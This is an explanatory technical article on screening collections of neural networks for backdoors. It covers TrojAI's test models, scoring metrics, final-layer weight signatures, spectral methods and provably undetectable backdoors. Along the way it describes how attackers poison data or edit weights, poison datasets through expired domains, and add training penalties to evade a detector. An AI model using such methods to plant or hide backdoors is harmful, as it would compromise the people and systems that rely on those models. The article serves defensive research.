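# Screening many neural networks together for backdoors, compared with testing them one at a time

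## Backdoors, and the ways of looking for them in finished models

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other input the network works normally, so a person who downloads or buys it can use it for months without noticing anything wrong. Most detection methods examine one network at a time. Batch screening compares each network with many others, either by analysing the whole collection jointly or by measuring each network against a reference population of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Both approaches depend on backdoored networks sharing something that clean ones lack.

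### A backdoor in a digit classifier

In a simple case from *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) trained 450 small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They left half of the networks clean. For the other half, they stamped a white patch, 4 pixels by 4, on the lower right corner of 0s in the training data and relabelled those images as 9. The patch is the trigger, and 9 is the target class, the wrong output that the attacker wants. On ordinary digits, the backdoored networks averaged 98.85% accuracy, against 99.02% for the clean ones. The backdoored networks' attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, was 99.92%.

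A buyer who tested one of these networks in the usual way, on digits it had not seen in training, would find about 17 more mistakes per 10,000 images than a clean network makes. Two clean networks that started from different random weights may well differ by as much. The test does not activate the backdoor because no test image carries the patch. TrojAI's *Introduction*, part of the documentation of a US research programme on backdoors, says that an effective attack needs a trigger that is rare where the model normally operates, because a common one would activate the backdoor during testing and raise suspicion.

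Guessing the trigger is impractical. Even a tester who knew that the trigger was a 4-by-4 patch, with each pixel either black or white, would face about 41 million combinations of pattern and position in a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image.

Attackers have many other options. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes image triggers that work only on one source class, only in one region of the picture or only in one colour. To tie a patch to one class, the programme's engineers also pasted it onto images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so a tester who tried the right patch on the wrong class would see a correct answer. Other triggers, such as a sepia tint, cover the whole image. In language models the trigger can be a phrase, and the effect can be subtler than a wrong label. Some of the programme's models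 answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product.

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who has the weights can edit them directly. Reese and colleagues cite one such attack, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts and often reached success rates near 100%.

### What the defender has to work with

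*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), separates methods that look for corrupted training examples from methods that flag corrupted models after training. Someone who receives a finished model from a third party can use only the second kind, because the training data stayed with the supplier. This defender has the weights, can run the model, and may have a few clean inputs to try, but has no triggered ones.

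Securing the training data instead is rarely realistic. IARPA (2024), the US intelligence community's research agency, which ran TrojAI, pointed out that modern training sets are vast, public and crowdsourced, and that many developers start from a model someone else published. A backdoor in that model could survive when developers adapt it.

Hugging Face's repository is the main place where developers share such models. The company's *Hub documentation* puts the number of public models there at over 3 million; Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million for 2025. Screening all of them at ten minutes per model would take about 57 years of machine time, though nobody needs to screen them all. In TrojAI's threat model, which fits this setting well, an attacker downloads a popular model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name.

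Researchers have shown that they can plant hidden triggers in models, but Reese and colleagues write that such triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that trials of the programme's detectors on repository models have found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Detectors miss some backdoors, so the trials are weaker evidence than they sound. Still, a screener should expect most models in an ordinary collection to be clean, which greatly affects where to set the threshold.

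### Three procedures that compare models

Several quite different procedures go by the name of comparing models, and they need different materials.

In a joint analysis, each verdict depends on the rest of the batch. Hossain and Oates feed example images to every network and record the activations (the internal values the images produce). They then decompose the data from all the networks at once into components that the networks share to different degrees. In one run of 38 networks, this method produced a 38-by-38 table of correlations, and a network counted as backdoored if it correlated significantly with at least one other backdoored network. Replacing some of the other 37 networks can therefore change the verdict on a network whose weights have stayed the same. The screener also has to rerun the decomposition when new models arrive.

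A trained detector is a classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored, with each whole model as one training example. Its input might be simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and the largest value. The detector is fixed after training, so its result for one model doesn't depend on which other models are tested. Most of the work comes at the start, because someone must make or find labelled models that resemble the ones to be tested. The first full round of TrojAI supplied 1,000 labelled models.

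The screener can also measure how far a suspect lies from clean models alone, which avoids having to guess what attackers will do and build backdoored examples to match. In the narrowest version, the reference is a single trusted model that the supplier trained further (fine-tuned) to produce the suspect. Reese and colleagues found that a shared source model made detection significantly easier, because the detector could probe the difference between the two sets of weights for anomalies. But an unusual dataset or training recipe also moves a model away from its peers, so distance alone is weak evidence of an attack.

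These categories overlap a little. Hossain and Oates classify a test network by its correlation with networks already known to be backdoored, so their joint analysis also needs labelled examples.

Single-model detection uses only the suspect model's weights and behaviour, so it suits a model with no peers to compare it with. Its main technique, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if backdoored. This produces a candidate trigger that a person can test, but it needs heavy computation for every suspect. Comparison between models does not have a better record overall. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models for which reference sets existed.

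### TrojAI and its tests

Much of the evidence on all these methods comes from models built for TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in February 2019 and began in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, the agency planned a two-year programme, then extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. The final report is dated 23 January 2026. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with other laboratories, made the test models and ran a public leaderboard.

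NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds by task and date, from image classification in June 2020 to cybersecurity in December 2024. The test team produced 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them backdoored. The smallest models have a few small layers, and the largest have 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Datasets | Models | Example of a backdoor's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
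| Text tasks such as sentiment classification | 6 | 6,882 | An inserted phrase changes the label |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | A coloured polygon changes the class |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Altered file features make malware pass as harmless |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that act in a simulated world) | 4 | 1,912 | A pattern in view sends the agent into lava |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | A patch on a zebra makes the zebra vanish from the output |
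| Large language models | 3 | 194 | A phrase brings on an advertisement |

Large language models make up only 1% of the total, and one of the rounds that used them had just 12 test models.

For most rounds, NIST split the models into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set with labels and kept the test set on its own machines, where each team's detector ran in a sealed software container with no internet connection. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, and with enough submissions they could tune a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set, which was also hidden, to measure how much this had happened. Keeping the models hidden also prevented teams from studying them by hand, since the aim was an automatic tool. In later rounds NIST released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

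According to NIST's submission instructions, the test software calls the detector once per model. A submitted container could include its own reference models and analyse one suspect model alongside them, but it never receives the test models as a batch, so the leaderboard did not measure joint analysis of a whole collection. Hossain and Oates ran their experiments themselves, on sets of models that NIST had released after the round.

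Where practical, the test team trained each model from scratch with its own random starting weights. This makes the weights vary widely among both clean and backdoored models, so they are harder to compare. For the object detectors and large language models, the team fine-tuned existing models instead. A good score on one round may therefore carry over badly to another, and NIST warns on its *Results* page that the leaderboard figures hold only for the dataset tested.

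False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A network can look backdoored because it was badly trained and keeps confusing two classes, or because it has a natural backdoor, a trigger-like weakness learned from ordinary data without an attacker. Adversarial examples, inputs optimised after training to fool a normal network, produce much the same behaviour. The test team tried to limit these false alarms by making its models accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues concede that the problem persisted and that teams had to write filters for it.

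### Scoring a detector

A detector typically estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor, and the screener flags every model whose estimate is above some threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the screener flags. In the run of 38 networks described above, Hossain and Oates flagged 19 of the 22 backdoored networks and 3 of the 16 clean ones, a detection rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 19%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

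The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every backdoored model scores above every clean one.

Cross-entropy measures the probabilities themselves. If *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the detector's estimate, the loss on that model is

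−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

and the score is the average over all models, with lower values better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores ln 2, or about 0.693. NIST set the pass mark for the first round at 0.3465, half of that. Confident errors are expensive. An estimate of 0.6 for a clean model costs 0.92, an estimate of 0.9 costs 2.30, and an estimate of 1 costs infinity, although with a threshold of 0.5 all three are the same false alarm.

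TrojAI initially ranked teams by cross-entropy. Reese and colleagues recount that the early detectors often gave probabilities that were on the correct side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and that teams spent much of their time on calibration. Teams also learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1 to avoid the largest penalties, which improves the score without detecting more backdoors. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main metric. ROC-AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so recalibration that preserves the ranking does not change it.

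Early results suggest how noisy these scores are. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the best entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.971 and a cross-entropy of 0.225 on the holdout set. Two other teams, both with a ROC-AUC of about 0.895, had cross-entropies of 0.399 and 0.414. Both had beaten the pass mark on the test set but missed it on the holdout set. NIST put the 95% confidence intervals at about 0.12, so with 100 holdout models, the misses could be due to chance as easily as overfitting.

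ROC-AUC is coarse when there are few test models. In the round with 12, an even split would give only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and a single pair in the wrong order would move the score by almost 0.03. ROC-AUC also averages over every threshold, including those that flag half of the clean models. Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can therefore catch very different shares of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%, which is closer to the rate needed for screening thousands of mostly clean models.

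## What a group of models can show that one model cannot

A detector that scores highly on a labelled collection of models has found some difference between the backdoored and clean ones, but that difference could have at least three causes. The backdoored models may contain the same trigger. They may contain different triggers that work by the same mechanism, a shortcut to the target class. Or their training may have differed from the clean models' in some way unrelated to backdoors, leaving an artefact in the weights.

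### Trigger, mechanism or artefact

Models that share a trigger usually got it from the same source. One supplier may plant the same backdoor in every model it sells, or one poisoned dataset may reach many developers. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could poison such a dataset. Some large datasets are hosted across many web domains, and an attacker who buys a domain that has expired can replace the files there. Developers who still trust the address will then download the poisoned versions. Developers may also build on a starting model that already contains a backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders (networks that turn pictures into features for other models to use).

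Backdoors created independently can still share a mechanism. One attacker might use a yellow square as the trigger and another a sepia tint, with different target classes, but both would have to teach a network to ignore the rest of the image when the trigger is present. If networks tend to learn this in similar ways, their weights may show similar traces. Not every backdoor targets a single class, though. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) distinguishes the common single-target attack from the all-to-all attack, which permutes the labels. When the trigger is present, a network with an all-to-all backdoor might classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on.

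Artefacts are a particular problem in experiments, because the same people usually make both the clean and the backdoored models. Suppose they train the backdoored models slightly longer than the clean ones. A detector that picks up the effects of longer training could separate the two groups perfectly but fail on anyone else's models. Poisoning also has side effects. For example, relabelled images enlarge the target class, which might change the weights even if the images carried no trigger.

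Changing the trigger between training and testing helps to show what a detector relies on. One TrojAI team trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, using a checkerboard as one trigger and a watermark as another. Its detector compared the networks' sorted weights, and Reese and colleagues report ROC-AUCs of up to 0.99 even when the training and test triggers differed. In the best cases, the detector therefore did not need a shared trigger. It could still have relied on an artefact of the training process, since one team trained all the networks. A stricter control would add clean networks trained on just as many images containing the trigger, but with the correct labels.

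### A signature in the final layer

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues traced one shared mechanism to the last layer of image classifiers. A classifier turns the picture into a list of features, *z*, then multiplies *z* by a matrix that has one row of weights for each class. It predicts the class whose row gives the largest result. In most such networks the features come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so no feature is negative.

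During training, each example changes the row for class *i* by

η(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*z*,

where η is the learning rate, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for the class on the label. Each row therefore adds up the features of its own class and subtracts those of all the others.

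Poisoning changes this for one row. The attacker stamps the trigger on examples from every class and gives them all the target label, so that the trigger works on any picture. Most of each picture remains visible, so its features still include those of the original class. The target row therefore adds up features from every class, while each other row adds up only those from its own class. Since the features are never negative, the target row's weights should have an unusually large sum. This argument doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose.

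To find such a row, Fields and colleagues take the average weight of each one, which ranks the rows just as their sums do, and compute

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

This is the statistic of Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. For a network with eight classes, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. If seven of the averages run from −0.020 to −0.004 and the eighth is 0.016, *Q* is 0.020/0.036, or 0.56, and the eighth class is the probable target. If the eighth average were 0.004, *Q* would be 0.33 and the network would pass.

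Fields and colleagues tried the test on 676 of TrojAI's image classifiers, 174 of them backdoored, from seven architecture families. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Filters that recolour the whole picture were harder to detect, and the paper gives conflicting figures. In the text, the miss rate is 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but in the table it is 16.3% at the same false positive rate. The table looks more reliable, because its miss rate falls to 4.7% only when the false positive rate reaches 44.6%. Fields and colleagues also set the thresholds using the same models they tested, so results on new models would probably be somewhat worse.

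They also checked whether class size could explain the signature, using a set of German traffic signs in which one class has 210 training images and another has 2,250. The target row stood out with either class as the target. This comparison used only one network for each target, but it is some evidence against class size as the explanation. In a larger test on the same data, the *Q* values of 20 clean and 40 backdoored networks did not overlap.

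The Q-test compares the classes within one network, so it can run without any other model, but a second model can reveal changes that the test misses. Fields and colleagues examined an age classifier with a backdoor from TrojanNN, an attack that builds its trigger from a finished network and then retrains part of that network. Compared with a clean counterpart, the target class's row of final-layer weights had a higher average and the other rows had lower averages, as expected. But the target row's average had started unusually low, so it still did not stand out from the other rows after the increase. Reference models also help to set the threshold, because the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets, as Reese and colleagues note.

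An attacker who knows about the test can add a training penalty that keeps the target row's average close to those of the other rows. When Fields and colleagues did this, accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%, which many attackers would accept. However, the penalty also shifted many of the target row's weights to the same small negative value, a new pattern that the researchers could easily see by eye. If an attacker made a whole batch of models this way, the models might well share that pattern.

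The argument also assumes that the trigger works on every class. If it works on only one source class, the target row gains the features of just one extra class. An all-to-all backdoor adds the features of one extra class to every row, so no row should stand out.

### Adding up twenty weak signals

Pooling models can help a great deal when each one contains only a faint trace of the backdoor. Suppose every model gives 2,000 measurements, which in clean models are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A backdoor adds the same fixed pattern to the measurements of every model that has it. The squared entries of this pattern sum to 60, so a typical entry is about 0.17, well below the noise's standard deviation of 1.

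The simplest statistic for one model is its energy, the sum of its squared measurements. For a clean model, the energy averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 2,000), or about 63. The backdoor adds 60 on average, a shift of 0.95 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1% of clean models would catch only about 9% of backdoored ones.

A screener with 20 such models can add up their energies and also compare the models in pairs. The inner product of two models is the sum of the products of their corresponding measurements. It averages 0 for two clean models, with a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45, and it averages 60 for two models with the same pattern.

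| Statistic | Shift caused by the backdoor | Standard deviation for clean models | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of one model | 60 | 63 | 0.95 |
| Total energy of 20 models | 1,200 | 283 | 4.2 |
| Sum of inner products over 190 pairs | 11,400 | 616 | 18.5 |
| Inner product of one suspect with the average of 19 known backdoored models | 60 | 13 | 4.7 |

The pairs do much better than the energies because there are more of them. Twenty models have 20 energies but 190 pairs. The advantage grows as the square root of one less than the number of models, and there is no advantage with two models.

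A group total does not identify which models are backdoored, so the last row of the table matters most to a screener. Averaging 19 known backdoored models cancels much of their noise and leaves a good estimate of the pattern. A twentieth backdoored model shifts by 4.7 standard deviations when measured against that estimate, instead of 0.95. The screener would then catch about 99% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%.

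The gain from comparing pairs depends on the backdoored models sharing a pattern. If each model's trigger adds a pattern in its own unrelated direction, the inner products average out to zero and the gain disappears. The total energy still shifts by 4.2 standard deviations, so the screener could tell that something was wrong with the group, but each model alone shifts by only 0.95. Clean models might easily share a pattern too if they all learned the same task. Their pairs would then correlate, and a shared component of squared length 60 would produce the same 18.5 standard deviations without any backdoor. The screener therefore has to subtract whatever clean models have in common first, which requires some models known to be clean.

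The example also assumes that the screener already knows which 20 models to compare. If those 20 are instead hidden among 200, adding up all 19,900 pairs leaves the signal at 11,400 but raises the noise to about 6,300, so the shift drops from 18.5 standard deviations to 1.8. The screener could in principle search for the group of 20 with the largest sum. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ such groups, so even if all 200 models were clean, the largest sum could reach roughly 11 standard deviations by chance. A backdoored group of 20 would still stand out at 18.5, but a backdoored group of five would not, because its sum would shift by 4.2 standard deviations and chance alone could produce about 6.6 among groups of that size.

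No computer can try 10²⁷ groups, so a screener would use a method such as singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the whole collection varies most. This works roughly when the backdoored models' squared lengths add up to more than √(200 × 2,000), or about 632, a threshold that comes from a standard result on large random matrices. Reaching it takes at least 11 backdoored models here. Independent vector analysis (IVA) and PARAFAC2, two joint decompositions, also search for shared components without requiring the screener to know which models have them.

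Tran, Li and Mądry showed the same effect on real data in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), although they pooled training images inside one network rather than whole models. They took 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones with the same label and recorded the network's features for each. The lengths of the feature vectors overlapped substantially between the two groups, but scores along the leading singular direction separated them clearly. In one experiment, adding poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the length of the average feature vector rose only from 89.4 to 89.7. The method failed on raw pixels, where the trigger was too faint.

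Those poisoned images all had one trigger and passed through one network, so a common direction was to be expected, but separate models might not share one. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for a backdoor direction in each of a set of image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They knew the trigger, so they averaged the difference between a network's activations on triggered and clean versions of the same images. Within each network, one direction accounted for most of the backdoor's effect. Removing it from the weights cut the average attack success rate of 33 networks from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

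The evidence that this carries over from one network to another is weaker. Karayalçin and colleagues found that a given attack tended to take effect at similar depths in the network, whatever the dataset or the share of poisoned images. Inside the network, fixed patches worked differently from subtle triggers that vary with the picture. This suggests one mechanism per type of attack rather than one for all backdoors. The worked example also requires a much closer resemblance than similar depth, because its pattern had to match measurement by measurement.

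### Suspiciously similar or suspiciously different

Researchers have built some defences that treat models as suspicious if they resemble each other, and others that do so if a model resembles nothing else.

FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, treats similarity between participants as a sign of attack. In federated learning, many participants train copies of one model on their own private data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker can join under many identities, whose changes point in much the same direction because they serve the same goal. Honest participants' changes differ more because their data differ. FoolsGold adds up each participant's changes over time, compares the totals in pairs and gives less weight to participants that are too similar. It misses an attacker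 who uses only one identity, as its inventors acknowledge, and it can mistake honest participants with nearly identical data for attackers.

Outlier detection assumes that clean models resemble each other and that a backdoored one differs from them. It is suited to catching a lone attacker, but does badly when clean models vary widely or when backdoored models have contaminated the collection used to define what is normal.

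The two rules can produce opposite results on the same models. Suppose 40 models in a collection of 200 come from one supplier and contain the same backdoor. A rule that flags models far from their nearest neighbours may pass all 40, since each has 39 close neighbours, while a similarity rule flags them. If the 40 are instead harmless adaptations of one popular model, all trained on the same public dataset, the similarity rule still flags them. It is safer to flag a group of models that all differ from clean references in the same way. The inner products measure this shared difference once the screener has subtracted the part that the clean models have in common.

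In FoolsGold, the server can also compare participants' changes weight by weight, because all participants start every round from the same model. Most screeners lack this advantage, since two networks trained separately may store the same feature in different places.

The triggers in TrojAI's test models varied too much to give more than a little help to methods that depend on a shared trigger. Fields and colleagues describe polygon triggers that covered 2% to 25% of the object in the picture, and training sets in which 2% to 50% of the images were poisoned. Reese and colleagues add that a single model could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. A screener can still use a batch of such models to learn how much clean models normally vary, and to look for measurements that different triggers affect in the same way. One such measurement is Dixon's *Q*, which a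 successful attack on all classes should push upwards whatever the trigger's shape or the target class.

Real attacks may be less varied than TrojAI's tests. The test team varied its triggers because it wanted detectors that would generalise. Someone who uploads a hundred backdoored models might well reuse one trigger for convenience, and comparing those models could then reveal more than it would on a benchmark.

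### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors can, in theory, defeat every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes two kinds of construction. One works for any classifier and adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only run the model will never find an input on which it differs from the original. A screener who can read the weights might still notice the code or circuitry for this check.

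The other kind is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple types of model. In one of them, random Fourier features, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden structure along a secret direction, which serves as the key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and get a different output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, provided that a problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. That result assumes it is hard to solve sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting a faint direction with few non-zero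 entries in noisy data.

These results do not cover the ordinary poisoned networks on which Fields and colleagues tested their signature. They also do not directly address batches, but a hybrid argument, a standard tool in cryptography, extends them to batches in which the attacker chooses a fresh key for every model.

Suppose no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one with an advantage (detection rate minus false positive rate) greater than ε. Take a batch of *m* clean models and replace them with backdoored ones, one at a time. If an efficient batch test distinguishes the all-clean batch from the all-backdoored batch with advantage δ, then at least one of the *m* replacements must raise the probability that the test flags the batch by δ/*m* or more. The batches before and after that replacement differ in only one model. A tester with one suspect model could therefore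 put it in that position, make all the other models, and run the batch test. This would test a single model with an advantage of at least δ/*m*, so δ cannot exceed *m*ε. If ε is one in a trillion, testing a batch of 1,000 models gives an advantage of at most one in a billion.

The argument fails if the attacker reuses a key. To build the rest of the batch, the tester would have to make other backdoored models with the same key as the suspect, and only the attacker knows that key. The attacker then loses the proof that the backdoors are undetectable, but this does not give the screener a working test. Whether such a test is possible depends largely on how the backdoor is constructed. Sparse principal component analysis becomes easier with more data, and each extra model with the same key adds data, so a large enough batch might expose the backdoors in random ReLU networks. For random Fourier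 features, the usual hardness assumption already allows any feasible number of samples from one secret direction, so even a reused key might stay hidden.

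## Putting different models into a form that can be compared

The worked example with 20 models assumed that each of the 2,000 measurements meant the same thing in every model. Raw weights rarely meet this condition, so comparing two weight files entry by entry usually means comparing unrelated numbers. The first practical step is to turn each model into a list in which each position means the same thing for every model.

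### Why raw weights do not line up

A network stores its weights in tensors (arrays with one or more dimensions), and the number and sizes of these tensors vary between architectures. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare weights directly only between models with the same layers, connections and tensor sizes. If a few tensors differ, such as the final layers of models with different numbers of classes, they leave those out.

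Two models of the same architecture can still store the same function differently. Permutation symmetry means that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its function unchanged. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁ReLU(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + *a*₂ReLU(*w*₂·*x* + *b*₂)

| | Incoming weights *w* | Bias *b* | Outgoing weight *a* |
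|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2, −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 |

For the input (1, 0), unit 1 produces 2 and unit 2 produces 0, so the output is 6. Swapping the units only swaps the two terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every input. But the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 0, 3, 1, 1, −1, −2) to (1, 1, −1, −2, 2, −1, 0, 3). The two lists are 7.9 apart, although each is only 4.6 from a list of zeros. Averaging them, as the earlier example averaged 19 backdoored models, gives a network that outputs 1 for (1, 0) instead of 6.

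The units in a hidden layer of size *h* can be ordered in *h*! ways. The MNIST networks of Hossain and Oates have a layer of 512 units, which can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways.

The scale of a unit's weights is arbitrary too. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change the output. Unit 1 could equally have incoming weights of 20 and −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.3. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list more of these symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a layer of tanh units, for example, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit has no effect. In a transformer's attention layers, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix has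 no effect if the keys are adjusted to compensate. An attacker could apply such changes to a finished model without retraining it or damaging the backdoor.

Networks that start from different random weights end up with their hidden units in different orders, and the units may not match one to one even after reordering. Models fine-tuned from the same original largely keep its order, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little.

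### Activations on common inputs

The screener can compare the models' activations on the same probe inputs instead of their weights, as Hossain and Oates did in *TEN-GUARD*. They used only the final layer's activations, because adding the hidden layers gave worse results, and applied the method to three image architectures (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and Inception-v3). A classifier's outputs also come in a fixed order, one per class, and reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not affect them.

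Hidden activations contain more detail, but the order of the hidden units is again a problem. One remedy is to compare the probes with each other within each network. If *Z* has one row per probe and one column per hidden unit, then *ZZ*ᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows. Reordering the columns of *Z* doesn't change *ZZ*ᵀ, and 100 probes give a 100-by-100 table however wide the layer is. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, two established ways of comparing networks, use tables of this kind.

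The main weakness is that clean probes do not contain the trigger, so the comparison works only if the backdoor has also changed how the network handles clean inputs. The models must also accept the same probes, which rules out comparing a digit classifier with a sentiment classifier.

### Random projection

Random projection turns a layer of any size into a list of numbers of fixed length. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, reduced each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers. The usual method is to multiply the layer's *d* weights by a random matrix with 2,000 rows and *d* columns. If the matrix entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/2,000, the squared distance between two projected layers equals the original squared distance on average and is typically off by about 3%.

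A digit classifier with six layers became a 6-by-2,000 table. For TrojAI's object detectors, Hossain and Oates used the last 30 layers. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to combine the rows into four for the digit classifiers and ten for the object detectors, which retained 90% of the variance. Skipping PCA lowered the ROC-AUC considerably, and using fewer or more components also lowered it. In *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024), Hossain and Oates kept the 2,000-number projection and added TrojAI's image classifiers, for which PCA needed 21 components.

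Making two lists of numbers the same length doesn't make their entries comparable. Random projection preserves distances, so the two versions of the two-unit network would still be about 7.9 apart. Layers of different sizes also need different random matrices, so the seventh number from one layer has no particular relation to the seventh from the other.

The projected weights still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on 50 digit classifiers in the 2022 experiment. Some useful information must have survived, perhaps the overall size of each layer's weights, which random projection roughly preserves. Random projection is safest for compressing data that already line up.

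### Statistics, histograms and singular values

Summaries that ignore order are another way to compare layers of different sizes. Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that calculates each layer's minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, along with measures of asymmetry and of how heavy the tails are. It also treats the layer as a matrix *W* and calculates:

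- the Frobenius norm, ‖*W*‖ = √(sum of the squared weights), which measures overall size;
- the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the factors by which *W* stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions;
- the stable rank, ‖*W*‖²/σ₁², which is 1 if *W* has only one non-zero singular value and rises as others approach the largest.

In the two-unit network, the matrix of incoming weights has singular values of 2.30 and 1.30 and a stable rank of 1.32. Swapping the units changes none of these values, but rescaling a unit does. Multiplying unit 1's incoming weights by 10 changes the singular values to 22.4 and 1.34, even if the outgoing weight is adjusted to keep the network's function the same.

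The final report's formula for stable rank contains a mistake. It defines the L2 norm in the same way as the Frobenius norm and then divides one by the other, which would give 1 for every matrix. The denominator should be the largest singular value.

Singular values require a matrix, but a convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional tensor, so the screener has to choose how to reshape them. A 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 tensor could become one 64 × 576 matrix or nine 64 × 64 matrices, with different singular values. The screener has to reshape every model in the same way. The mean and the other simple statistics do not depend on this choice.

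A histogram keeps more of the distribution than a few statistics do. SRI International, another TrojAI contractor, used 100-bin histograms for both weights and eigenvalues. The bins must have the same edges in every model, and they should record fractions rather than counts if layers differ in size. The screener can also calculate statistics for each channel of a layer, which may reveal a local change that doesn't show in statistics for the whole layer. But hidden channels have no fixed order, so the screener must then sort these statistics or summarise them again.

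A single statistic may reveal very little about whether a network has a backdoor. Huster and colleagues found that backdoored ResNets from TrojAI's September 2022 image-classification round did not have larger weights than clean ones, although one might expect them to because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The average Frobenius norms of the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) given the norm of each tensor separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly, so the pattern across layers contained some information that the average did not.

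Most of these features are quick to calculate, but singular values can be slow to calculate in large models. ICSI's detector took about 10 minutes to process all the models in one reinforcement-learning round. An object-detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and calculated eigenvalues for many tensors.

### Sorting the weights

Tensor sorting removes the effect of order without discarding any values. The screener flattens each tensor into a list and sorts it in ascending order, so a given position always holds the same quantile. In the two-unit network, the incoming weights become (−1, 1, 1, 2) whichever unit comes first. But sorting removes the information about which weights belong to the same unit. A network whose units had incoming weights of (1, −1) and (2, 1) would give the same sorted list but compute a different function.

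Huster and colleagues tested sorting with a linear classifier, which scores a model by a weighted sum of selected entries. One set of models came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest with 250 labelled networks for each task, half of them backdoored, all trained from random weights. They compared these with TrojAI image classifiers that the test team had fine-tuned from pre-trained models. The final report reprints the results:

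| Networks | Starting weights | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
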